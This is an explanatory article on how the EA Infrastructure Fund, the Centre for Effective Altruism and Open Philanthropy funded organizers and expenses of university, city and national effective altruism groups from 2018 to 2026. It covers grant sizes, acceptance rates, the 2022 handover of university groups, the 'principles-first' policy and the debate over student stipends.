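# EA Infrastructure Fund grants to university and local effective altruism groups

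## What the groups do and who pays for them

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to do good, and then act on them. Zach and Oscar (2026), the chief executive and chief of staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), reduce it to the question of how to do the most good with one's time and money. Some members give to global health charities or campaign against factory farming, while others work on dangers that could kill or disempower much of humanity, including risks from advanced AI. Hundreds of university, city and national groups introduce newcomers to these ideas. The EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) passes donors' money to projects meant to strengthen the movement. It has funded some of the groups since 2021, and until August 2022 it was one of the main places where a student could apply for pay to run one.

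### A university group's year

Groups start the year by recruiting. Most universities hold an activities fair (a freshers' fair in Britain) where new students look for clubs to join. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Tabling guide and club fairs* advises organizers to put a good part of the first semester's resources into the fair. In *Some advice the CEA groups team gives to new university group organizers* (2022), Jessica McCurdy thought outreach might take more than 90 percent of organizing time for about the first two weeks. After that, she wanted organizers to do less outreach and spend at least a fifth of their time studying the problems they talk about. She also thought attendance was a poor target because free snacks will raise it.

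Groups recruit people for the introductory fellowship, an unpaid course of readings and discussion that usually lasts eight weeks. Joris P described one student group that recruited twice a year and was trying a four-week version, because a shorter course competes better for students' attention. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program* covers ten universities, including Harvard, Oxford and Stanford, where CEA was testing closer support for groups. Almost every group there had 20 or more signups in autumn 2024, and CEA hoped that each would have at least 50 students a year finishing the course by 2026–27. A typical group gets less support and is probably smaller.

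Organizers also meet members one to one. *One-on-ones*, a CEA resource page, lists uses for these meetings: welcoming a newcomer, answering doubts, and discussing donations or a career. McCurdy recommended holding many of them with the most committed members, and running sessions where those members apply together for career advice from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. She reasoned that someone who builds a career around a carefully chosen problem may do orders of magnitude more good than someone who redirects a few donations. If she is right, an organizer should judge the year by what a handful of members do next. CEA applies the same logic to its pilot groups, aiming for eight or more people in each graduating class to take significant action on EA principles.

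Students who finish the course may go on to advanced reading groups, conferences or a retreat. *Midwest EA's Next Steps Retreat Post-Mortem* describes a weekend retreat that four groups in the American Midwest held in April 2022 for promising members who had recently completed a fellowship. *We Ran a "Next Steps" Retreat for Intro Fellows* reports that talks by professionals made EA careers seem attainable to students who had only read about them. That finding is based on the organizers' impressions and a feedback form, which can't show what the students did afterwards.

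University groups need new leaders when their organizers graduate. *What university groups may be doing wrong in leadership succession* describes groups that grow, then lose traction and sometimes go inactive, often around a change of leadership. A group can fail to find a successor or fail to train one, so CEA wants its pilot groups to identify incoming organizers early and write down how the handover works. It also offers organizers a checklist template for planning the semester, which came with *Launching the new EA Groups Resource Centre*.

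### City groups, paid staff and two kinds of cost

City and national groups don't lose their members to graduation every few years, and many of those members already have jobs. The groups with professional staff help people find their way around policy hubs and take next steps, and they incubate new organizations, according to *Transitioning the Community Building Grants program* (2026) by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). CEA looked into drafting a standard playbook for these groups but found it difficult, because the best ones run very different programs and much depends on who leads them. In 2021, for example, the Czech national association wanted to build links with government bodies, political parties and companies, translate introductory texts, and give books to students who did well in science competitions.

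Many city and university organizers are volunteers. Some students have received a stipend for part-time work, and a few people have run university groups as a full-time job. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2024) counted only two full-time organizers it was funding at EA university groups. Paid staff are more common in the larger city and national groups, though CEA found in 2021 that about half of the places with the most highly engaged members had no paid organizer.

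A group has two kinds of cost, organizers' time and group expenses. In *Funds are available to fund non-EA-branded groups*, Buck Shlegeris told EAIF applicants in 2021 that they could ask for $20 to $50 an hour for their time, including payroll tax, depending on their cost of living. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of these groups, later used narrower ranges. A commenter on its 2024 announcement that it was ending undergraduate stipends quoted its rates as $21 to $27 an hour for American undergraduates and $25 to $32 for other part-time organizers.

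A group's expenses are books, rooms, food and banners. *Group Support Grants*, from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), sets default amounts of $400 to $1,500 a year for a small group and $4,500 to $9,000 for a large one, adjusted for the local cost of living. The guidelines allow up to $5 a person per event for snacks. A two-night retreat can cost up to $150 a person, and CEA has a higher bar for approving one. The grants can't pay for anybody's time, which is expensive. One undergraduate on $24 an hour, working ten hours a week for thirty weeks, would cost $7,200, which is within the default range for a large group's expenses for a whole year.

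Funders handled organizers' pay and group expenses separately. *Mentorship and Funding*, an older page from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), already had one channel for people who worked on community building and another for what groups spent. A grantmaker can check a catering budget against a price list, but funding an organizer requires a judgment about how well that person will do. Bergal and Zabel, writing for Open Philanthropy in August 2022, acknowledged that the results are relatively difficult to measure. CEA also assesses organizers before it pays a group's expenses, requiring one of them to pass a 20- to 25-minute interview on EA knowledge and organizing instincts. About three quarters of active lead organizers pass.

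### The three funders

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has the most day-to-day contact with organizers. It runs conferences, online courses, the EA Forum and support programs for groups. It had 66 core staff at the end of 2025 and operating costs of $21.8 million that year. Open Philanthropy has supported CEA for many years, so much of what CEA spends on groups comes from the same source as the stipends described above. CEA's groups team has decided on both expense grants and Community Building Grants (CBG), the program that has paid organizers since 2018. In 2021 CEA told CBG applicants that it would consider an organizer's past work and plans, how engaged or promising the current members were, and the chances of producing more such people. It now favors what it calls principles-first groups, which teach impartiality and attention to scale and let members work out for themselves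 which cause to serve. CEA's *Apply now Group Support Grants are back* (2025) says that groups should inspire more people to do as much good as they can with their careers.

Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker whose main backer is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its University Organizer Fellowship was a grant program with no course attached. The money came from the budget for longtermist work, meaning work motivated by the view that improving the long-term future is especially important. Program staff chose the recipients. They would fund groups on AI safety, forecasting or rationality as well as EA groups, including those mainly concerned with present-day problems. Asya Bergal, who evaluated organizers, looked above all for people who were truth-seeking, understood their subject, cared about the group and didn't put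 others off. She gave less weight to ambition. She worried more about an ambitious organizer with a weak grasp of the ideas than about a less ambitious one, because the ambitious organizer could misrepresent the ideas to more people. She also preferred a small core of members having good discussions to a group constantly trying to attract more members.

EAIF was called the EA Community Fund until late 2018, when new managers took over and renamed it the EA Meta Fund, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Announcing new EA Funds management teams*. Effective altruists use "meta" for work that helps other projects do good. The managers did not expect to fund local groups, since CBG already did that, and the fund had made one such grant before. In 2020 Jonas Vollmer, then head of EA Funds, which runs EAIF and three other funds, announced the present name. The name changed because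 of a trademark infringement claim, and the fund's scope stayed the same.

In March 2021 EA Funds announced a new committee of Max Daniel, Buck Shlegeris and Michelle Hutchinson, with Vollmer as interim chair. Shlegeris had worked on AI alignment research and recruiting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Daniel managed a research program at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Hutchinson helped run one-to-one advising at 80,000 Hours. Vollmer and several CEA trustees had chosen the three members after work tests and references. One of those trustees, Claire Zabel, later helped launch Open Philanthropy's student program, so the people behind the three funders overlapped. A reader objected that everybody on the committee seemed to be a longtermist. EA Funds replied that it had received many more strong applications from longtermists, that it wanted to add others, and that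 Ben Kuhn, a guest manager for the first round, worked on nearer-term problems.

Two months later CEA asked EAIF to consider paying organizers at groups outside CBG's reach, and Shlegeris became the main person assessing them. The fund set its own criteria, which CEA expected to resemble those for CBG. In its May 2021 report, the fund said it backed student groups because they had been a leading source of the movement's most committed members, and because it saw considerable room for growth. It gave no figure alongside that claim. Shlegeris also argued that supporting student groups well was so important that several teams should try different approaches at once, even while CEA was expanding its own support.

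EAIF is meant mostly to distribute individual donors' money, but Open Philanthropy has also contributed. It gave $500,000 in October 2021, according to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*. Under a plan described in a 2023 statement that Longterm Wiki reproduces, Open Philanthropy would match donations to EAIF at two to one, up to $3.5 million, to help the fund stop relying on its support. Daniel, who had become chair and had also joined Open Philanthropy's staff, was to step down as chair at the same time. By April 2025, Open Philanthropy was contributing to EA Funds' running costs but not its grants.

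The ownership is harder to follow, partly because "Centre for Effective Altruism" was once also the name of the legal entity that later became Effective Ventures. EA Funds and CEA were a single project inside that entity from 2017 to 2020 and then separate projects. Caleb, Zach and Oscar, who between them led the two projects, announced in April 2025 that the projects would merge and leave Effective Ventures as one organization called CEA. The merger took effect on 1 July 2025, but CEA was still part of Effective Ventures in February 2026.

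Under the merger terms, donations to EAIF stay with EAIF, and its managers still recommend grants, subject to CEA's review. The fund cannot pay for CEA's operating costs. Caleb and colleagues acknowledged that grantmakers working inside CEA might have a bias toward its interests that they could not fully remove, but they judged that the fund was more likely to survive there than alone. In April 2026, EA Funds began looking for a full-time head of EAIF, who will also oversee a smaller, separately funded CBG program.

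The periods below concern organizers' pay at universities; CEA offered grants for EA groups' expenses throughout.

- 2018 to May 2021: CEA, through CBG, with applications closed to most newcomers from August 2020.
- May 2021 to April 2022: CEA at 17 selected universities, and the EA Infrastructure Fund elsewhere.
- April to August 2022: Open Philanthropy, to which the Centre for Effective Altruism redirected its university organizers, alongside EAIF.
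- August 2022 to December 2024: Open Philanthropy, once the EA Infrastructure Fund had stopped taking most university applications.
- January to July 2025: CEA for a few full-time EA organizers; Open Philanthropy for graduate students and full-time staff at AI safety and other non-EA groups.
- Since July 2025: CEA for full-time EA organizers, and the nonprofit Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* program for AI safety groups, with graduate stipends still unsettled at its launch.

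## What the fund paid for and how it chose

### From application to decision

The EA Infrastructure Fund took applications only in funding rounds until June 2021, when EA Funds began letting people apply at any time, according to *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*, the EA Forum's index of posts about the fund. Managers first "desk-rejected" applications that were outside the fund's scope or clearly too weak. In the early 2021 round, they desk-rejected 21 of 79 applications and fully assessed the other 58, according to *The EA Infrastructure Fund also has $1.2–$4 million in room for more funding*.

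Shlegeris and his colleagues assessed groups by talking to the applicants and reviewing their plans, according to the account he wrote with Daniel and others of the grants of May to August 2021. From September, Emma Williamson, an assistant fund manager, did most of this work under Shlegeris's supervision, using a process the two had developed. Assistant managers could interview applicants and recommend a decision, but the permanent and guest managers made it. After consulting the other EA Funds, the managers planned to assess every local group themselves, including groups focused on animals, rationality or existential risk. They expected most of what they learned about organizing to apply to groups on any subject.

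The reasons fund managers published are mostly about people. Shlegeris backed Emma Abele and James Aung's plan to support student groups because they had run two of the most successful ones, at Brown and Oxford, and had a good reputation among people he had talked to. According to the EA Infrastructure Fund, he called a $30,000 grant to the leaders of the Czech national association a gamble on the association, and a strongly positive opinion from someone he trusted made him keener. Choosing this way lets a manager use knowledge that an application form wouldn't capture, but it also favors applicants whom the manager's acquaintances already know. In *Brief updates on EAIF* (2024), Harri Besceli wrote that he had been drafting rubrics for different kinds of application but had become less keen on them, because good rubrics are hard to write and a bad one can be worse than none.

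A manager could also grant more or less than an applicant requested. The fund cut a request for a year's pay for an organizer at the University of Auckland to six months, and it gave a student-led organization in Birmingham $10,000 for an event when the organization had requested $5,025. It referred some applicants to private donors. EA Funds reported that the median response took 27 days and the average 42 between June 2023 and March 2024. Besceli's main aim in 2024 was to meet deadlines. But in *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement* (2026), the director of EA Funds acknowledged that some applicants had waited too long.

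Organizers who wanted more money had to apply again. Shlegeris planned to find out whether student group organizers had found Abele and Aung's team particularly helpful, and to judge the quality of what the team produced. Managers could also compare a grantee's original plans with what had happened since, and they asked grantees to fill out a short form after six months.

### What the group grants bought

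The fund made 68 grants worth $2,445,941 in the last four months of 2021. *September-December 2021* (Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2022) lists 34 payments under group organizing. These add up to $377,725, about 15 percent of the total, with a median of about $8,400. Three websites in Norway, Germany and Sweden that collect donations for effective charities got $608,500 between them.

The share going to groups rises to 31 percent if two separately listed recipients are included. Cambridge Effective Altruism got $200,000 for an office, facilitators' pay and full-time staff. The Global Challenges Project, as Abele and Aung's team was by then called, got $174,000 for its own staff and for student groups it managed. Adding grants to national groups in Norway and Estonia and to two organizers in Zurich brings the share to 36 percent.

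From May to August 2021, the fund made seven local organizing grants totaling $162,263, most of them for national or regional communities such as those in Denmark, Malaysia and the Spanish-speaking world. By autumn, most of the payments were for university groups.

Georgia Tech's group was one of the cheaper ones. The fund paid two part-time organizers $5,760 and $3,000 to found it and run six introductory fellowship cohorts. The fellowship had 34 members that autumn, and the group received 145 applications for its spring programs. Williamson wrote that quantity is not always a good metric, but she thought the number of applications was a good sign of the organizers' hard work. It is also evidence of demand at Georgia Tech, though some students may have applied to more than one program, and it doesn't show how many finished.

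James Lin received the largest payment on the list, $60,000 for six months' salary and accommodation. This was almost seven times what Georgia Tech's group got. Lin was to move to Boston and work full-time on the Harvard and MIT groups, with some biosecurity community building. Daniel and colleagues gave no results for his grant.

UCLA's group got $17,380 for the fall and $25,098 for the winter. The money paid lead organizers and facilitators and covered six fellowship groups, weekly dinners, a research program, workshops and a marketing experiment. The group at St Andrews spent its whole $3,100 on pay for eight student mentors, which would have been less than $400 each if split equally.

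Organizers' departures affected several of these grants. Carnegie Mellon's $13,080 grant ended early because the head organizer took time off for another project, and one of the two organizers at the University of Southern California left for another offer. Amherst's group got $3,059 for a semester in which its main goal was to find a successor before the primary organizer left. The fund also paid Daniel Wang $22,620 for work he had already done at Brown over several years. The money may have helped him to do more.

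Ten of the 34 payments were below $5,000. Together they came to $27,077, about 1 percent of the round, though someone still had to assess each one. A reader of the May to August report suggested that EA Funds save managers' time by refusing small requests or approving them by category. Another commenter wanted people to feel free to ask for $1,000 to $5,000 when that suited the project. The managers were short of time and had shortened their reports for that reason, but they thought that more applications for very good projects would help the fund more than extra hours spent on the applications it already had.

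### Residencies and retreats

In the summer of 2021, about ten people who worked on student groups lived together in Oxford. Abele and Aung ran the program, and EAIF gave $55,200 for the participants' travel and stipends. Shlegeris expected organizers from less established groups to do better after a summer with experienced ones. The program went about $10,000 over budget. The fund covered this in a later grant of $105,318, most of which paid for the team's expansion. The program cost about $6,500 a participant, before the team's salaries. The fund paid another $25,000 for Jake McKinnon to live there too, because he had a strong record of deepening organizers' understanding of EA ideas.

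Shlegeris later wrote that there was solid evidence of the summer's value, but he didn't describe the evidence. The fund kept backing the same team. The 2021 grant reports list $418,518 for Abele and Aung's projects, including $84,000 for salaries in the spring. That total is more than the 34 group organizing payments combined.

Retreats for newcomers cost less. Harry Taussig got $8,075 to hold one for introductory fellows from the University of Pennsylvania, Swarthmore, Haverford and Bryn Mawr. The fund also paid $31,000 for a central venue in Oxford where the student group could hold all its events for seven weeks. The organizers wanted more informal conversation, and the managers thought the results could help other student groups decide whether to rent venues.

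### The rise and fall in grants

The fund reported its grants in less detail after 2021. *June 2023* (Barnes and Zhang, 2023) covered the next year and a half in a single report, and Besceli (2025) gave totals for 2024 and most of 2025 in a fundraising appeal. Of the two acceptance rates in the table, only the second counts desk rejections.

| Period | Total | Grants | Accepted after full assessment | Accepted, counting desk rejections | Source |
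| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2021 | $1.22M | 26 | 45% | 33% | EA Infrastructure Fund |
| May–Aug 2021 | $1.70M | 42 | 71% | not given | Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues |
| Sept–Dec 2021 | $2.45M | 68 | 78.5% | not given | Daniel and colleagues |
| 2022 | $11.27M recommended | 264 | 51% | 44% | Barnes and Zhang |
| Jan–early June 2023 | $2.08M recommended | 83 | 43% | 34% | Barnes and Zhang |
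| Mid-June 2023–Mar 2024 | $1.70M recommended, $1.39M paid | 49 recommended, 41 paid | 28% | 18% | EA Funds |
| 2024 | $1.4M | 40 | not given | not given | Besceli |
| 2025, up to the year-end appeal | $2.4M | 34 | not given | not given | Besceli |

The rows can't be added up because two of them include January to March 2024. Recommended sums also overstate what the fund paid. In *EA Infrastructure Fund's Plan to Focus on Principles-First EA*, Parikh and Zhang (2023) counted $18.9 million in grants from the start of 2020 to late 2023. But the rows for 2021, 2022 and early 2023 total $18.7 million, and the roughly $1.8 million awarded in 2020 brings that to about $20.5 million. The fund probably never paid some of the grants recommended in 2022.

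The managers attributed their 78.5 percent acceptance rate for late 2021 to an unusually large fraction of applications from university groups, which they accepted more often than others. But their footnote defines the rate as grants made divided by applications rejected. By that definition, 78.5 percent would mean they accepted 44 percent of the applications they assessed. They probably meant the percentage of assessed applications that they accepted, since they had thought the previous rate of 71 percent looked high and had asked the executive director of EA Funds to spot-check their decisions.

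The grants in the three reports for 2021 total about $5.4 million, close to three times the total for 2020. Donations fell from $1.7 million in the first eleven months of 2020 to $1.4 million in the same months of 2021. Large funders filled the gap. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, gave $699,000, and Open Philanthropy supplied over 80 percent of the fund's money in 2022.

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors. The following month Markus Amalthea Magnuson, whom the fund had supported in 2021, asked on the EA Forum why the fund seemed to have paused its grantmaking and payments it had already approved. Barnes and Zhang later warned that if donors kept giving at their post-FTX rate, the fund would be unable to make about $3.5 million in worthwhile grants over six months. The grants it recommended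 fell from an average of $940,000 a month in 2022 to about $180,000 a month between June 2023 and March 2024.

FTX can't explain all of that, because the fund had already sent most of its university applicants elsewhere in August 2022, as *The EAIF is discontinuing most university group funding* announced. The fund was also becoming less dependent on Open Philanthropy. By late 2024 money was no longer the constraint. Besceli wrote in *EAIF isn't currently funding constrained* (2024) that the fund had $3.3 million available, had granted $1.1 million so far that year and would not change its immediate decisions if it got more. Staff time may have been part of the problem, since he worked on the fund for about 20 hours a week and three of his colleagues for about five hours each. In December *Ideas EAIF is excited to receive applications for*, by his colleague Jamie Harris, invited requests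 from below $10,000 to above $500,000.

By May 2025 the fund no longer had a surplus. It had raised its bar for grants and was appealing for donations, according to the EA Infrastructure Fund's *Update: EAIF is now more funding constrained* (2025). EA Funds' *April to June 2025* (2025) explained that new grants had to wait in June and July while EA Funds merged into CEA. The fund still gave out more in 2025 than in 2024, through fewer but larger grants that averaged about $71,000, twice the 2024 average. Besceli expected the year's total to reach $2.8 million and said the fund would need to raise $1.9 million to match that in 2026.

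### The turn to "principles-first" grants

In December 2023 Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, proposed a narrower purpose for EAIF. He thought its ultimate goal had been confused. Managers had to compare, for instance, the value of a career in a longtermist field with that of a career devoted to present-day problems, without a settled view on how to do so. The fund also now relied more on individual donors, who could not easily judge whether it was doing well.

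Parikh wanted the fund to concentrate on principles-first EA. It would pay for research that helps people choose between causes, communities of people trying to do as much good as they can impartially, and tools that help them reason. A national EA coordinator would qualify, but an AI safety group, an animal welfare group or a university society for global health would not. A group for professionals in an American technology hub might or might not qualify, depending on how much of its discussion was about AI safety. In 2021 the fund had planned to assess local groups whatever their subject, and it gave $4,395 to start an animal welfare subgroup at Bristol University. The new rules would probably have excluded that grant. University EA groups were within the new rules, although the fund had stopped taking most of their applications more than a year earlier.

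The change reflected Parikh's view of what these groups are for. He thought that EA had once brought thoughtful and selfless people together but had since moved toward recruiting them, and that it had recently done little to notice new problems worth working on. He conceded that a movement more focused on recruitment might be better for the world. If the most important problems are already known, a donor who cares about results may do better to fund recruitment for them directly. The case for general groups is stronger if their members might find important problems outside the existing causes.

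A commenter named Jason pointed out that longtermist and animal welfare projects could turn to other EA Funds, but the Global Health and Development Fund wasn't accepting applications. Zhang agreed that this was the most important short-term problem with the plan. He wasn't sure that donors wanted to pay for such projects, or that good grantmakers were willing to assess them.

The new policy is hard to see in the grants. Groups with a particular focus, such as policy or rationality, received 23 percent of what the fund paid out between June 2023 and March 2024, but three quarters of that was a single $233,000 grant for career advice and community building among British civil servants. Without that grant, the share would have been about 7 percent, close to the 6 percent that community building for a specific cause or career path received in 2024. General EA groups received 33 percent in the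 earlier period and 26 percent in 2024.

Parikh had also suggested measures of success, such as the number of people who use EA principles to guide large decisions. In September 2024 Besceli said the fund was happy with its focus and wasn't planning to clarify it further for now. By spring 2026 the new director of EA Funds called the fund's future focus an open question for its next head. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* was still advertising that job in the summer, with a deadline of 11 August.

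### City and national groups after 2022

The 18 grants to EA groups between June 2023 and March 2024 averaged about $25,000, more than twice the average for group organizing in late 2021. They paid mainly for city, regional and national work. EA Italy's two half-time co-directors received $34,509 and $23,622 for a year, and the smaller sum also covered some other expenses. EA Oslo got $7,000 for someone to lead it eight hours a week for six months, or about $34 an hour. EA Philippines got $15,100 for two months' work by five people, equivalent to 2.5 full-time jobs, or about $3,000 for each month of full-time work.

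The managers explained one of the smaller grants in terms of cost. EA Sweden asked for $9,218 to hold a three-day conference for 100 people, or $92 a head. EA Funds reasoned that this was far cheaper than EA Global, CEA's main conference series. The managers thought that even if each attendee gained less, the Swedish conference would be a better use of money than an extra donation to CEA. They also thought an extra donation to EAIF was probably not much better than one to CEA, so the conference should also be a better use of money than the fund's other marginal grants.

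The comparison depends on the value of a place at each event, which the managers did not give. If a place at EA Global costs ten times as much, the Swedish conference is the better buy only when its average attendee gains more than a tenth as much. Attendees might gain less than that if most of the 100 already knew each other and went home to the same jobs, or much more if a few changed careers because of somebody they met. The cost per attendee would be the same in both cases. The managers did say that they had allowed for lower quality and that the group had a good record, and a mistake would have cost less than $10,000.

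The fund's managers went further in estimating the benefits of a shared office in Amsterdam. They valued each hour of work there at €50 and expected about €30,000 of benefit. This was more than the fund's $23,000 subsidy but well below the full cost, of which the subsidy covered only about 40 percent. New connections might have made up the difference, but the managers had found no story about them that they considered a "slam dunk".

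### Looking back at past grants

The fund has paid for at least one published evaluation of its own grantees. In 2021 it gave the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute $1,700 for Nuño Sempere's assessment of the EA Wiki, an online reference work that the fund supported, and it invited people to propose similar evaluations of other projects. The fund then published less about its grants. Barnes and Zhang wrote that it had put off payout reports after 2021 because it was short of staff, while EA Funds launched a public database with basic information on each grant. Barnes and Zhang also revisited a few decisions. For example, some managers had come to think that they had overestimated how much a book-distribution project would change people's donations, though they still thought the grant was worth making.

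When a reader of the March 2024 report asked for evaluations of earlier grants, the fund replied that its next post should probably include them. It also mentioned a retrospective survey by Open Philanthropy as a guide to what works, but acknowledged that the survey did not replace evaluations of the fund's own grants. In September Besceli announced that Alex Barry was carrying out a retrospective evaluation and that the fund planned to publish a version. Barry was to look at what the grants had led to, how their value was distributed and what the fund should do differently. He had worked on group support at CEA and had received two EAIF grants worth $22,915 in 2021.

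In an appeal at the end of 2025, Besceli promised a general update and a payout report within a few months. The EA Forum's index does not list Barry's evaluation or any payout report later than the one for March 2024, but the index may be incomplete, since it also omits the appeal.

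## How three funders divided and exchanged the work

### CEA narrows its program in 2021

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) started Community Building Grants (CBG) partly to help groups move from volunteers to full-time paid organizers, with grants typically between $5,000 and $100,000, according to its *EA Community Building Grants* (2019). By May 2021 the program was paying organizers at 16 groups. CEA had found strong organizers for New York and Cambridge University through open hiring rounds, but these took a lot of staff time, and the team was already busy with renewals and enquiries. It decided to run fewer, better-supported groups. According to *CEA's Community Building Grants are becoming more targeted*, CEA limited new grants to the places with the most highly engaged members and to selected universities. It chose the universities mainly for their record of producing influential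 graduates, such as Nobel laureates, politicians and major philanthropists.

CEA asked EAIF to consider everyone else. It said it preferred this to hiring more staff because a focused program would have benefits. When one reader asked whether this meant losing impact, CEA replied that it wanted to learn what full-time organizing should look like before expanding it. Another reader, Mathias, thought CEA had its priorities backwards, because large communities presumably already had capable organizers, while a city like Austin or Warsaw might have as much potential and nobody to develop it. CEA agreed about the potential but wanted the existing large communities to have paid organizers first.

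CEA continued to pay for expenses everywhere. Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues (2021) explained to applicants in *May-August 2021* that a student at a university outside CEA's list would therefore apply to EAIF for wages and to CEA for food. CEA usually commented on groups' applications to EAIF, but EAIF made the decisions. EAIF later appointed CEA staff as advisers to improve coordination. Joan Gass was the first adviser from the groups team, and Daniel and colleagues added Rob Gledhill and Jesse Rothman after she resigned.

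### Open Philanthropy takes over the universities in 2022

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) closed its program for selected universities less than a year later. The head of its groups team thought the team had tried to serve too many kinds of group at once: selected universities, new university groups, and large city and national groups. Demand for basic services at the selected universities had more than tripled in a year, so the team kept growing to keep up. The team also worried that it seemed to "own" the field and had discouraged others from experimenting.

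In a January 2022 survey that contributed to the decision, full-time organizers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford rated the usefulness of CEA's services at 4.2 out of 7 on average, and that of help from elsewhere at 5.1. Organizers at less established groups gave averages of 4.8 and 5.4. The gap may overstate CEA's weakness, because CEA had divided its services into more items and some of its retreats were for less involved organizers. For the Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford organizers, help from elsewhere included help from Shlegeris and Zabel, so CEA was partly competing with people from the other two funders.

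CEA sent these organizers to Open Philanthropy's new University Organizer Fellowship, which covered pay and expenses and was open to any university. Open Philanthropy also launched the Century Fellowship, which offered a few particularly promising people more than $100,000 a year for two years. CEA thought Open Philanthropy was better placed to help strong groups grow into larger organizations. By April 2024, Open Philanthropy had recommended about $5.9 million for its University Organizer fellows, whose universities included Harvard, Oxford, the Hanoi University of Science and Technology, and Lupane State University in Zimbabwe.

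For about four months after CEA's announcement, most university organizers could still choose between Open Philanthropy and EAIF for their pay. In August 2022, EAIF stopped taking applications from university groups that were eligible for Open Philanthropy's program. Daniel and Williamson, who wrote most of the announcement of this change, gave two reasons. EAIF had been short of staff for several months. They also thought that student organizers had such a large effect on the movement's culture that their funder should have time for strategy, which Open Philanthropy had and EAIF didn't. They acknowledged that they were partly deferring to Open Philanthropy, since they hadn't thought much about strategy for student groups themselves.

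EAIF continued to accept applications for:

- city and national groups, although it advised those eligible for CBG to apply there first;
- a student's own development or equipment, such as time to learn about a problem or a laptop;
- retreats, residencies and other projects involving several universities;
- organizations that support university groups, such as the Global Challenges Project;
- university groups outside Open Philanthropy's scope, perhaps ones on global health or effective giving, though EAIF had never received such an application.

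It referred groups focused on animal welfare to the Animal Welfare Fund, which ended its earlier plan to assess every local group itself.

### How separate the funders were

Daniel and Williamson expected the change to have some drawbacks. Organizers would lose EAIF's monthly check-ins, and Open Philanthropy would make more of the decisions, which meant "a higher correlation of errors across funding decisions". If each of two funders wrongly rejects one good organizer in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will reject a good organizer one time in 25. If they make the same mistakes, or if one of them leaves, the chance rises to one in five. An organizer could reapply to Open Philanthropy, usually after at least three months, but the same team would judge the new application.

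Bergal and Zabel also thought it was good to have several strong organizations in the field, for diversity of views and some competitive pressure. But EAIF and Open Philanthropy had never been fully independent of each other. Open Philanthropy, to which EAIF was sending applicants, was also EAIF's main backer. It made a grant to EAIF in 2021, supported it again in February 2022, and later recommended another $4,929,000 for it to regrant.

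Sharing a backer created a problem for EAIF. An organization funded by both EAIF and Open Philanthropy could end up with more money than Open Philanthropy had chosen to give it, and two sets of staff would have assessed it. In 2021 Daniel and colleagues adopted a default rule against funding organizations that had Open Philanthropy grants and planned to seek renewal. They allowed exceptions for urgent, unexpected needs and for separate activities, and the rule didn't apply to individuals. The rule saved work, but an organization that Open Philanthropy had underfunded could not normally get a second opinion from EAIF.

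EAIF had also given money to CEA, including some specifically for CBG, according to EA Funds' *Will the EA Infrastructure Fund make grants to Effective Ventures Foundation*. Fund managers with close ties to an applicant could not advocate for a grant to that applicant.

EAIF and Open Philanthropy shared staff until they separated in 2023, when Daniel, who worked for Open Philanthropy, stopped chairing EAIF. According to Longterm Wiki, the chair of the Long-Term Future Fund, which EA Funds also runs, resigned too. Under Open Philanthropy's matching offer, donors would have to give $1.75 million to get the full $3.5 million, so Open Philanthropy would supply two thirds of the money raised even if the campaign succeeded.

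### Whom Open Philanthropy accepted

At the August 2022 handover, the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) was accepting just under 85 percent of applications from university groups, while Open Philanthropy was accepting about 68 percent. EAIF did not say whether either figure counted applications rejected without full assessment. Earlier that month, Bergal and Zabel had reported offers to 47 of the 78 organizers their team had evaluated directly, or 60 percent. EAIF expected Open Philanthropy's bar to be somewhat higher than its own. The acceptance rates are consistent with that, but Open Philanthropy may also have had weaker applicants, since it had just opened a program to every university in the world.

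One of Bergal's main requirements was that organizers understand the subject, and she gave them credit for knowing what they didn't understand. She also liked organizers to be conscientious and friendly, take ideas seriously, choose activities well, and be sharp enough that others would enjoy arguing with them.

Bergal was more lenient about truth-seeking and understanding when a group had another strong organizer who wanted the applicant on board, or when the applicant would mostly handle logistics. She was also more lenient with groups far from any EA hub, because fewer people there would have heard the ideas, a better organizer was less likely to come along, and a weak one would have less influence on the wider community. She thought her bar could be wrong in either direction. Weak organizers might do less harm than she feared, in which case Open Philanthropy should have funded more of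 them, or the bar might already be too low.

### Whether to pay students

Zabel wanted organizing to be an attractive career. She pointed out that organizers have to master difficult subjects, lead discussions among very bright students and run large events, often without a full-time manager. She had heard many anecdotes of low pay putting off promising people. But higher pay could also attract people who cared less about the group's goals, and it could look frivolous.

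In Bergal and Zabel's 2022 post, one of them gave an example of when a raise would be worth the money. Suppose paying an organizer $35 an hour instead of $20 adds five percentage points to the chance of a very strong group rather than a median one. The median group might have less than half as many strong members. She was "pretty confident" that the raise would be cost-effective, leaving aside the other risks.

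Zabel didn't say how many hours an organizer would work, so these numbers are only an illustration. At ten hours a week for 30 weeks, the raise costs $4,500 per organizer. Giving it to one organizer at each of 20 groups costs $90,000. On her assumption, one more of the 20 groups becomes very strong. If a very strong group has ten strong members and a median group has four, Open Philanthropy gets six more strong members for $15,000 each.

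Whether that cost is low depends on what those members go on to do. Zabel said Open Philanthropy valued their work very highly, but she didn't publish the organization's cost-effectiveness estimates, which were rough and partly sensitive. The five-point increase was also hypothetical. If the raise adds only one percentage point, each extra strong member costs $75,000. Zabel wasn't sure the program would achieve the effect she described, but thought it was an experiment worth trying for a few years.

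Open Philanthropy (2024) ended its experiment with undergraduate stipends after a little more than two years. It stopped accepting applications after 31 December 2024, for both EA and AI safety groups, and called the decision difficult. In its surveys, organizers said the stipends had increased their motivation, hours and effectiveness, and a few said they couldn't have organized without one. Open Philanthropy considered the average effect substantive but not enormous. But organizers also said that other students often had a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends, or that they themselves were reluctant to mention them.

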